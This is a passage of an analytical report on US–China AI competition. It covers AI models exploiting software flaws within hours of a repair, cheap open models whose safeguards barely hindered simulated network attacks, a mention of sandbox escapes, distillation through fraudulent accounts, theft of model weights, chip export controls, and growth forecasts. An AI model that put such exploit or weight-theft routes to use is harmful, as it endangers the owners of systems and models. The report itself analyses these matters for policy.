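Attackers are traditionally thought to have the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to close them all. AI also speeds up attacks. Most attacks use flaws for which the software's maker has already released a repair that some customers haven't installed. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports a test of how long customers have to install a repair before AI can exploit the flaw. Given recent repairs to 21 flaws in the core of an operating system, Mythos used 18 of the flaws to crash the machine and built eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. It also built working exploits from 8 of 18 repairs to Firefox. Companies often need far longer than a few hours to install a repair, because they have to test it first and may have to shut systems down.

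Anthropic's own results support this. In its test on widely used open-source programs, Mythos 5.1 found flaws in 78.7 per cent of trials, about the same as Mythos 5 and Opus 5. But it achieved the most serious kind of exploit on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. Defenders mainly need to find flaws so that they can repair them, and the models barely improved at that. They improved a lot at exploiting flaws, which is the skill attackers need. This pattern may not last, because Anthropic reported that its next version was better at finding flaws, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

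Attackers will also get cheap models without working safeguards. AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far. The open models' safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't cut off those who misuse it, as it could with a closed model.

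Defenders may have the advantage because they can find and repair flaws first. They own the source code, which attackers often lack, and a single repair protects every user who installs it. Anthropic tries to widen this advantage by letting anyone use Fable to look for flaws in source code while blocking the same search in finished programs, where attackers are more likely to look. There is some evidence that going first works. Flare's *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity* cites data from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and a member of Project Glasswing, showing a sharp rise in monthly bug repairs in 2026. The Firefox test on which Mythos 5.1 did so well also supports the defenders a little, because Opus 4.6 had already found those flaws and Mozilla had repaired them in the next version.

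Moonshot makes the related argument that open models help people check old code that rarely gets a security review. This is true, but the owners of such code are also the least likely to have anyone available to check it.

Whether AI favours attackers or defenders depends largely on how quickly repairs reach the machines that need them. A browser updates itself within days, so its users may well end up safer. Hospitals, power companies and government offices run old systems that they can't easily switch off, so the British advice to install repairs within hours is close to impossible for them to follow. For the next few years AI will probably favour attackers against these systems, which a hostile state would most want to reach. Both the United States and China have many of them, so each has reason to fear the other's models. This puts hacking in the most dangerous corner of Jervis's table,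 where attack is easier than defence and the same tools serve both. That could change if defenders learn to automate repairs as well as AI has automated exploits.

### Guessing at a model that nobody has released

A government will have trouble finding out how dangerous a rival's model is, even when the model's maker publishes a lot about it. Even people with direct access to Mythos Preview misjudged it. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, some of those who thought it no better than GPT-5.5 had tested an earlier version with the same name. AISI's first evaluation also used the earlier version, according to a summary of Epoch's article on the site jc-aiwiki. When AISI tested the newer version, it succeeded on The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also solved a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do.

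Outsiders also learn of new models late. The research organisation METR (2026) recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic announced the model. A foreign analyst wouldn't have learned much about the previous model's hacking ability by buying access to its public version, Fable 5.1. That version usually passed the hacking requests it detected to the older Opus 4.8, so outside tests would mostly have measured Opus 4.8.

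Someone who knew which model a rival had would still be unsure what the model could do. AISI capped each attack on its simulated networks at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still rising at the cap. A government with a large data centre could use far more tokens.

Foreign governments can learn more about a state's missiles than about its hacking models. Satellites can see missiles, and because missiles have to be tested, radar can track their flights and show roughly how far they go. A state can also fire a missile into the ocean to impress its rival and still have the rest of its arsenal, whereas if it proves that a hacking model works by showing an exploit, the rival repairs the flaw.

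Neither country can be sure what the other's models can do. Americans can download and test Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not the version that scored 90.5 per cent, and they don't know what else Chinese laboratories have kept back. Beijing can read Anthropic's long reports and AISI's test results, which is more than any missile manufacturer would publish, but it has to trust that they are complete. It also can't tell whether an American company is holding a model back for safety, as Anthropic said it was, or so that American intelligence can use it first, perhaps against Chinese AI laboratories.

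## American data centres, Chinese adoption and the economic advantage

Governments can hide a hacking model more easily than they can hide how fast their economies grow. Growth also matters more in the long run, because a country pays for its ships, missiles and laboratories out of what it produces. If AI raised one country's growth well above the other's, the slower country would eventually fall behind in most kinds of military strength, however well designed its weapons were.

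### The two bets

*Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report by the American bank JPMorganChase, describes the United States as betting that the country with the most capable models will gain a lasting advantage, while China bets that cheaper models will matter more if enough factories, offices and machines use them.

The American bet is extremely expensive. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026 and spent more than $210 billion of it between July and September. Some of this has little to do with AI, since about a third of Amazon's spending that quarter was outside its cloud business. Fitzgerald thinks the four could spend $1 trillion in 2027. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports that the finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects a total of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, which would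 be larger relative to the economy than the railway, highway or telecoms booms.

China's largest technology and telecoms companies will invest about 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI this year, according to the research firm Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. That is double the 2025 figure but only about a sixth of American investment. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which maps more than 1,000 Chinese sites, finds a smaller gap in data centre buildings.

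| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2025 (JPMorganChase) | $490bn | $98bn |
| AI investment in 2026 (Rhodium Group) | about $800bn | $139bn |
| Capacity of all data centres (Everlyn and colleagues) | 56 gigawatts | over 24 gigawatts |

The last row is a poor guide to AI because it includes older sites and ones that run ordinary websites. The first two rows come from different counts, so the change between them doesn't measure growth.

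China spends less partly because American export controls limit the chips it can buy and because money is short. Stan (2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder in *China’s AI financing gap*: "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." American companies are under financial strain too. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. But American companies can borrow on a scale that Chinese companies haven't attempted.

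China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published its "AI Plus" plan in late August 2025. The council wants manufacturers to use AI at every stage from design to servicing, farmers to use smart machinery and drones, and firms in finance, law, transport and trade to use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). It aims for agents and "smart terminals" to pass 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, when it expects the "intelligent economy" to be a "major growth pole". A separate plan for factories, published in English by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 "benchmark enterprises".

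These targets measure how many people have the technology, not how much more they produce with it. The State Council counts AI-equipped phones, computers and cars as smart terminals, so China could get a good part of the way to 70 per cent just because people replace their old phones.

Washington's equivalent is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which prioritises faster innovation, energy, data centres and secure supply chains. Trump's officials wrote in it that AI could bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. Neither document contains a forecast of economic growth.

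The two bets partly overlap. The American plan also treats slow adoption by large organisations as a bottleneck, and the Chinese one also calls for AI-driven scientific discovery and very large computing clusters. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that speeds up many industries and aren't aiming for AGI. He added that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI.

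### What AI has done to output so far

The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the data centre boom. He found that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on them was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which counts towards other countries' GDP. The boom also raised share prices, which made shareholders richer and readier to spend, and including that effect brings the gain to about 0.6 per cent. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) similarly found that AI investment greatly increased demand in the first nine months of 2025 but contributed less to GDP growth once they subtracted imports.

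These figures measure the effect of building data centres, not of using AI. A data centre adds the same amount to GDP in the year it is built whether it is later used to design new drugs or stands empty. In Furman's model, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the year after the boom ended and share prices fell back.

If AI multiplies economic power, it ought to raise productivity. Economists measure this with total factor productivity, the part of growth that doesn't come from extra labour or capital. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a version from the San Francisco Federal Reserve that also removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure grew by 0.07 per cent in the year to March 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 per cent. One year of data is noisy, but it gives little sign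 of an AI productivity boom.

Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They judge that AI has had a small effect on overall productivity and that its recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Furman thinks a small gain is starting to appear "if you squint", but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

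The best comparable Chinese figure is the economist Lu Zhe's estimate, in Caixin's *AI如何拉动中国经济* (2026), that AI added 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points to China's growth rate in 2025–26. Lu counts the growth of the AI industry itself, its orders from other industries, and exports. Furman counts only the extra spending on data centres and measures the level of GDP instead of its growth rate, so the two estimates are only roughly comparable. Even so, China seems to have gained at least as much as the United States from far less investment. A likely reason is that China makes much of its own equipment and sells more abroad, while Americans import most of theirs. China's statistics bureau similarly credits AI with raising demand for chips, servers and smart devices in *AI applications expand, fueling China's economic growth* (2026).

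The lift hasn't been enough to pull the Chinese economy out of its property slump, and Ji (2026), in *AI has boosted the US economy*, asked why AI was doing more for the United States. Lu's estimate measures sales and investment, so it doesn't show whether AI Plus has made Chinese factories more productive, which is the plan's purpose.

So far, AI has given neither country much of an economic advantage over the other. Both have had a modest boost from building and selling the equipment, but no clear gains from using it.

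### Why the forecasts disagree so much

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known cautious forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will take over or assist by the average saving on each. He used estimates that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those within ten years, which is 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Experiments with writers, customer service agents and others suggested that AI cuts the total cost of such tasks by about 14.4 per cent. The result is a productivity gain of roughly 0.66 per cent, spread over a decade. Extra investment would bring the gain in GDP to about 1 per cent.

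Some of those inputs now look too low because they are based on what models could do in 2023, but raising them changes the result less than one might expect. JPMorganChase cites a McKinsey estimate that existing technology could in theory automate 57 per cent of American working hours. If firms automated all of those hours within ten years, and saved as much on each task as Acemoglu assumes, productivity would rise by about 8 per cent, or 0.8 per cent a year. That would be a very good decade for the American economy, but not explosive growth. Larger savings on each task would raise the figure.

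The forecasts of explosive growth come from models in which AI also does research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out several in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In an ordinary economy, better technology doesn't produce many more researchers, because people take decades to raise and educate. If AI can do research, a more productive economy can build more computers and run more AI researchers, which make it more productive still.

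Whether growth speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose a doubling of productivity also doubles the number of AI researchers. If the next improvement is 1.5 times as hard to find as the last, twice as many researchers will find it sooner, and growth speeds up by a third. If it is three times as hard, growth slows by a third.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But the number of components on a chip had doubled about twenty times since then, so each doubling made the next only about 15 per cent harder. For the American economy as a whole, their estimates imply that each doubling of productivity makes further progress more than eight times as hard. A runaway loop therefore looks plausible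 within computing but much less so across the economy, unless machines also replace workers in production. The economy could then expand its workforce by building more machines. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think it is plausible that growth could be ten times faster than today's if AI can replace human labour that broadly, but they caution against high confidence in this.

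Physical steps could also limit how much AI speeds up research. If a ten-month project consists of eight months of thinking and two of running experiments, an AI that thinks instantly makes it only five times faster. Drug trials, chip factories and weapons tests all depend on physical steps that take time.

The two camps differ in whether they assume AI will take over the discovery of new ideas or only do existing tasks more cheaply. Acemoglu left revolutionary changes to science out of his forecast because he thought them unlikely within ten years. That now looks like the forecast's weakest part. Carollo and colleagues write that AI already appears to be speeding up research in general. They point to its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and to its use in protein research and in developing AI itself. But mathematics needs no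 laboratory, so success there is a poor guide to how fast AI could develop a new battery or missile.

Productivity statistics can't yet show whether AI will bring modest gains or explosive growth, because in both kinds of model the gains are small while people still do most of the research. A flat figure for 2026 is consistent with both Acemoglu's view and a forecast of explosive growth in the 2030s.

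### What faster growth would mean for military spending

Small differences in growth take a long time to change the balance of power. If two economies start at equal size and one grows at 2 per cent a year and the other at 4, the second is about 21 per cent larger after ten years ((1.04 ÷ 1.02)¹⁰ ≈ 1.21). If the second grows at 20 per cent instead, it ends up about five times as large as the first. The table assumes that both countries start by spending 3 per cent of GDP on their armed forces.

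| | 2% against 4% | 2% against 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Faster country's annual military budget after ten years | 21% larger | 5.1 times as large |
| Faster country's total military spending over the ten years | 12% larger | 2.8 times as large |
| Share of GDP the slower country needs to match its rival's budget in year ten | 3.6% | 15% |
| Time until the faster economy is twice as large | about 36 years | just over 4 years |

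In the first case, the slower country can keep up by raising military spending from 3 to 3.6 per cent of GDP, which voters might dislike but would probably accept. China's official growth rate has exceeded America's by two percentage points or more in most years since the 1980s, and China took decades to become a military rival. In the second case, the slower country would have to spend 15 per cent of GDP, slightly more than the United States did at the height of the Korean War, and its rival would pull further ahead every year.

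The gap in equipment would grow more slowly than the gap in budgets because armed forces use ships and aircraft bought over many years, so total spending in the second case is only 2.8 times as large after a decade. A budget five times as large also would not automatically cancel out a rival's nuclear weapons.

Acemoglu's forecast implies a much smaller gap than either case. If one country got the whole 1 per cent gain he forecasts and the other got nothing, the second could match the first's military budget by spending 3.03 per cent of GDP instead of 3. That would leave almost no economic reason for an arms race. If one country grew at 20 per cent a year, the economic reason would be overwhelming, and both sides would see it early. After two years the faster economy would be 38 per cent larger, so its rival would know it was losing while it was still strong enough to act.

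### Ding's case for adoption over invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it spreads general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, than on whether it dominates the newest industries. This contradicts the common view, and Ding thinks that people who worry about which country will invent the best AI are focusing on the wrong thing.

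Ding's main example is the late nineteenth century. Germany led the world in chemicals, the most advanced industry of the time, and made nearly 90 per cent of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing, from sewing machines to bicycles, and the large number of mechanical engineers the country trained to use them. He tells a similar story about Britain in the first industrial revolution, when skilled mechanics put iron machinery to work in many trades. Japan, his example of the opposite, led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake their country. But the United States spread computing more widely through its economy and stayed ahead.

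Three cases are a small sample, and each has rival explanations. The United States had a much larger population and more land than Britain, and Japan had a financial crash. But Ding's account of how technologies raise output fits what has happened with AI so far. Models have improved greatly since 2022, while productivity has barely changed, and the Federal Reserve economists found that most firms had hardly begun to use AI.

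AI Plus closely resembles what Ding would recommend, though he has doubts about whether China can carry out such a plan. In an earlier article on China's "diffusion deficit", he found the country much weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them. There are only limited signs that this is changing. Chan reports that the Chinese robot maker Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but that is very few in a country with more than 100 million manufacturing workers. Chan also reports that downloads of Chinese models have overtaken those of American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, but downloads by foreign programmers don't make Chinese factories more productive.

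If Ding is right, a lead of several months in the best models matters little, because countries need decades to spread a general technology through their economies. A freeze on building more powerful models would also do less economic harm, because the two countries could go on for years finding uses for the models they had and still get most of the gains.

One reply is that AI could be the first general technology to do its own research. Steam engines and computers had to reach thousands of workplaces before they raised a country's output, and by then rivals could buy the machines or hire people who understood them. Automated research could take place in a few data centres owned by one company. A country with this ability might make decades' worth of discoveries without first training a generation of engineers, and before its ordinary firms had learned to use the previous year's models.

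This reply is strongest for software, where a discovery can be used immediately. A better battery or drone design adds nothing to a country's strength until somebody manufactures it, and China has the advantage in manufacturing. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan, and already makes many of the parts that robots need. American laboratories could therefore lead in discovery while China gained as much from the results, unless the United States kept its discoveries secret or quickly built up its own industry.

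Neither government has to choose between these theories, and both are hedging. Science comes first on the State Council's list, ahead of industry. The chip plants and computing clusters that would help China spread AI through its factories would also help it automate research. American officials who already believe in a race could see a Chinese programme meant for ordinary economic growth as an attempt to win it.

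## American controls on chip exports and the length of the American lead

American governments have acted on that suspicion since 7 October 2022. On that day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export licensing agency, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and the equipment used to make the chips. Because civilian and military AI use the same chips, BIS defined the restricted chips mainly by their performance.

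Nvidia got around the limits by selling China the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips. BIS closed that loophole a year later with two rules, one of them *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS said it aimed to stop China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips fast enough to keep them working, and blacklisted 140 more organisations. The law firm Kelley Drye reports in *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* that the stated reason was again advanced weapons.

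In 2025 Washington repeatedly tightened its controls and then loosened them. In January the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export AI chips to most of the world, but four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In April Washington blocked sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 rules, and in July it let them resume. In December Trump also allowed sales of the much faster H200, with a 25 per cent surcharge. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained restricted, according to Introl's *OpenAI's $7 Billion Australia Push*. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

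The US last tightened its controls on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The earlier rules restricted selling chips but not renting time on them, so a Chinese company could legally train a model on banned chips in Malaysia. The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres anywhere to have a licence to supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, a very small number for a data centre. Most chip buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences too,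 because BIS thinks chips sent there are especially likely to end up in China.

BIS justified the rule by arguing that advanced AI could help with weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons and cyber-attacks. It exempted recommendation systems for shops and social media, which it considered less of a threat. But there were other motives. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling, and adds that Trump often threatens Beijing over technology before meetings with Xi.

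### China's answers

China's quickest response has been to withhold minerals. On 3 December 2024, the day after the memory rule, it banned the sale of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into chips and weapons, to the United States. In October 2025, shortly after Washington extended its blacklist to companies' subsidiaries, Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals used in the magnets of motors and missiles. After Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, Washington suspended the blacklist extension and Beijing suspended the rare earth controls.

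The resulting truce was due to expire in November 2026. In September, the two sides extended it by two months, although American officials complained that rare-earth deliveries were falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). China's foreign ministry threatened countermeasures against the November chip rule and called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). The Shenzhen meeting then produced no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

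China's progress in making its own chips has been much slower. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's main AI chip designer, to produce 1.5 million this year, up from 800,000 in 2025. Huawei has put off selling them abroad because it can't meet demand in China (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Its newest chip has about half the computing power of an H100, which went on sale in 2022.

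The export controls are a large part of the reason. Without the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, Huawei's manufacturer fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's does. Memory is an even tighter limit. Huawei has been using up foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

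China was funding its chip industry before the controls began. Beijing set up its main semiconductor fund in 2014, and the second round, in 2019, was already larger than the first. The third, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), about as much as the first two together. The controls probably made this spending more urgent, but China would have subsidised the industry without them.

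### Arms race or trade rivalry?

Chip manufacturing is now fairly close to an arms race. The United States restricts chip exports to China because of what China's armed forces might do with them. China builds up its own industry because it can't count on buying American chips, and the United States tightens the controls when China finds a way around them. This is also a security dilemma, because controls that Americans regard as defensive leave China dependent on a rival for something it considers essential.

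The rest of the relationship fits the definition of an arms race badly. Export controls hold China back but add nothing to American strength, and American companies are building data centres mainly for commercial reasons. The reversals in American export policy, including the offer to sell China chips for a 25 per cent surcharge, are also hard to reconcile with a belief that chips will decide the balance of power.

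For now, the US–China competition is better described as a trade rivalry pursued partly for military reasons than as an arms race. It could become an arms race if the two governments took over the build-up from companies, or if either government came to believe that the other was close to a decisive lead.

### The lead in compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, counting the chips China makes itself.

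Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, used their cooling capacity to work out how much power the computers could draw, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated the campus's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest. The estimate has an uncertainty range of 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is only about 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

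| Measured in H100-equivalents | American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the leading chip designer in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) |
| A leading data centre (Cottier and Bye) | about 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 81,000 (Horinger) |

Horinger is two years behind the world's largest AI data centres. The largest had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the record has doubled every seven months since then. Horinger reached about 80,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI projects in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) that the site will have grown to 141,000 by early 2028, a size that an American site had passed by February 2025.

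These figures understate what Chinese companies can use, because much of their compute is abroad. In an October forecast, made before BIS acted, the Russian site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put the capacity China rents abroad at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That is more than Huawei's output this year, so the November rule could matter more than any of the earlier reversals.

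### The lead in models

Chinese models trail American ones by much less than the two years or so that would be expected if models depended only on the size of the largest data centre. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leading closed models by 93 days. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, reported in September in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open-weight models lag by an average of about four months on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. It calculates a lag of 4.4 months on METR's measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete. At that lag, when the best closed model can complete twelve-hour tasks half the time, the best open one can do the same for tasks of about seven hours.

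The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between American and Chinese models at only two to three months. Writing in late November, the commentator Michael Parekh expected the latest restrictions to extend the American lead to nine months. AISI found that open models lagged by four to seven months in hacking.

The estimates differ partly because each benchmark tests a different mixture of skills. In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend of one popular index and projected that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026. Raschka found them 93 days behind on that date. Dborin did not believe the projection, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months and much of the overall improvement in models had been in coding.

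Benchmarks also become less useful once the leading models get nearly everything right. Those models' scores can barely rise, so followers appear to catch up even if the leaders are still improving. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of tests for models from different periods. The same gap in points can also represent different amounts of time. The website *US vs China* cites a Stanford report in which the best American and Chinese models are 2.7 percentage points apart, which could be a few weeks of progress on an easy test or a year on a hard one.

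Estimates of the lead also depend on which models are compared. "Open-weight" and "Chinese" overlap but aren't the same. Amazon's open model Ergo is American and was 177 days behind on Raschka's count, while some Chinese companies now keep their best models closed. These comparisons also leave out models that nobody outside a company has seen. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so its lead over China looks longer if measured from April 2026 than from when the public could use a comparable model.

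The best Chinese models trail publicly known American ones by roughly three to five months in general ability. The gap is probably longer in the hardest work, such as writing exploits.

### How the lead leaks

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 showed how fast a method can spread. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests four months after o1 came out in preview. OpenAI had kept the details of o1's training secret, but it had announced that rewarding a model for correct answers worked, and that more computing made it work better, so rivals knew what to try. DeepSeek published its method along with the model, so American laboratories could learn from it too.

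Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value within a week of R1's release, because investors feared that good models no longer needed many chips. In hindsight, the fear was excessive and the model was overrated. Cloutier and colleagues say that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, from 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that American companies charge for. The controls also had not completely cut DeepSeek off from American chips. It trained R1's base model on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first controls.

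A second leak is distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is easier than developing the same abilities independently, just as copying a worked solution is easier than finding one. American companies forbid it, but Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have got round the ban with thousands of fraudulent accounts. Nobody has measured how many months distillation saves, and the companies that complain about it have a financial stake because they are losing sales. Rivals also can't distill a model that is not on sale, so a company can protect its lead by holding back its best model, at the expense of revenue.

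Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Part of the evidence is that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China.

The last route is theft of a model's weights, which hold the results of its training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A thief could close the whole gap in a day without understanding how the developer built the model, but would still need a lot of chips to run it for many users. The lag of three to five months can be explained without theft. But a longer lead would make theft more attractive, and the November rule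 removed the export category that the Diffusion Rule had created for model weights.

### Could the United States keep a lead of one to two years?

Anthropic argues in *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, that China has kept up despite a severe shortage of chips by using smuggled chips, rented data centres and distillation. If Washington closed these routes and tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment, the company argues, the United States might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better methods, so the advantage should compound as AI takes over more of the research.

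Anthropic has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion. In the future the paper recommends, Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies", leaving the rest of the world to American companies such as Anthropic. Anthropic also wants a law against distilling models like its own. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Anthropic also gives public-interest reasons, including the Chinese state's use of AI for repression and the hope that a comfortable lead would give American companies time to be careful.

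If the leaks stopped, a two-year gap in the size of data centres could conceivably produce a much longer lead in models. But a lead of 24 months, the top of Anthropic's range, is very ambitious. Suppose the lag was four months when the paper came out. For it to reach 12 months by May 2028, Chinese models would have to improve at two-thirds of the American pace, covering 16 months' worth of American progress in 24 months. For it to reach 24 months, they would have to improve at a sixth of the American pace. Either American research would have to accelerate dramatically while China's stayed slow, or Chinese progress would have to nearly stop.

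Asia Society objects that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. This counts against Anthropic's argument but doesn't refute it, because the gap might have closed entirely without the controls. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, accuses the company of ignoring contradictory evidence. The argument is hard to disprove, since its supporters could cite a long lead as evidence that controls work and blame a short one on loopholes.

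The November rule is a better test. If BIS enforces it and American companies also limit distillation, Anthropic's argument implies that the lag should grow noticeably during 2027. If the lag is still about four months at the end of that year, the case for a lasting lead will be much weaker.

The value of even a 12-month lead depends on what a country can do in that time. Anthropic expects new models to give armed forces new abilities "in weeks, not years", which is plausible for hacking but not for a system like Maven. "Superintelligence Strategy" discusses what a government might do with a much longer lead.

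Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Joe Biden, doubts that either country will get that far ahead. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, he expects two unequal AI powers and no clear winner. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single finish line, because the two countries are following different paths to leadership. In an earlier article, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Jim Mitre described at least five contests, including inventing better models, using AI in the economy and in national security, and shaping the technology that the rest of the world adopts. The United States could win the contest to invent better models and still lose one of the others.

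Anthropic also rejects the image of a finish line, so the disagreement is about how large a lead can get and how long it can last. Late 2026 looks more like Kahl's picture of two unequal powers. The United States is far ahead in compute and a few months ahead in models, while China is ahead in manufacturing and energy and controls minerals that American industry needs. That picture depends on American discoveries continuing to reach China quickly. If automated research took place in secret, on chips that China couldn't buy or rent, the gap could grow too large for the weaker power to feel safe.

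## The "Superintelligence Strategy" paper: decisive advantage and the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that a government that saw such a gap opening would sabotage its rival's AI projects before they could succeed. They hope that the fear of sabotage would stop both sides from trying for dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data. They published the paper in March 2025, four months after the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. They oppose that idea, arguing that satellites could easily spot a desert compound full of AI chips and that China would not "sit idle" while the United States built superintelligence there.

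The prediction of sabotage makes sense only if superintelligence could leave one country unable to defend itself against another. Otherwise China would have little reason to risk a war over an American data centre.

### From a research lead to new weapons

The paper's argument begins with fully automated recursive self-improvement, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which in theory equals a million human researchers. They assume only a tenfold speed-up in overall progress, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

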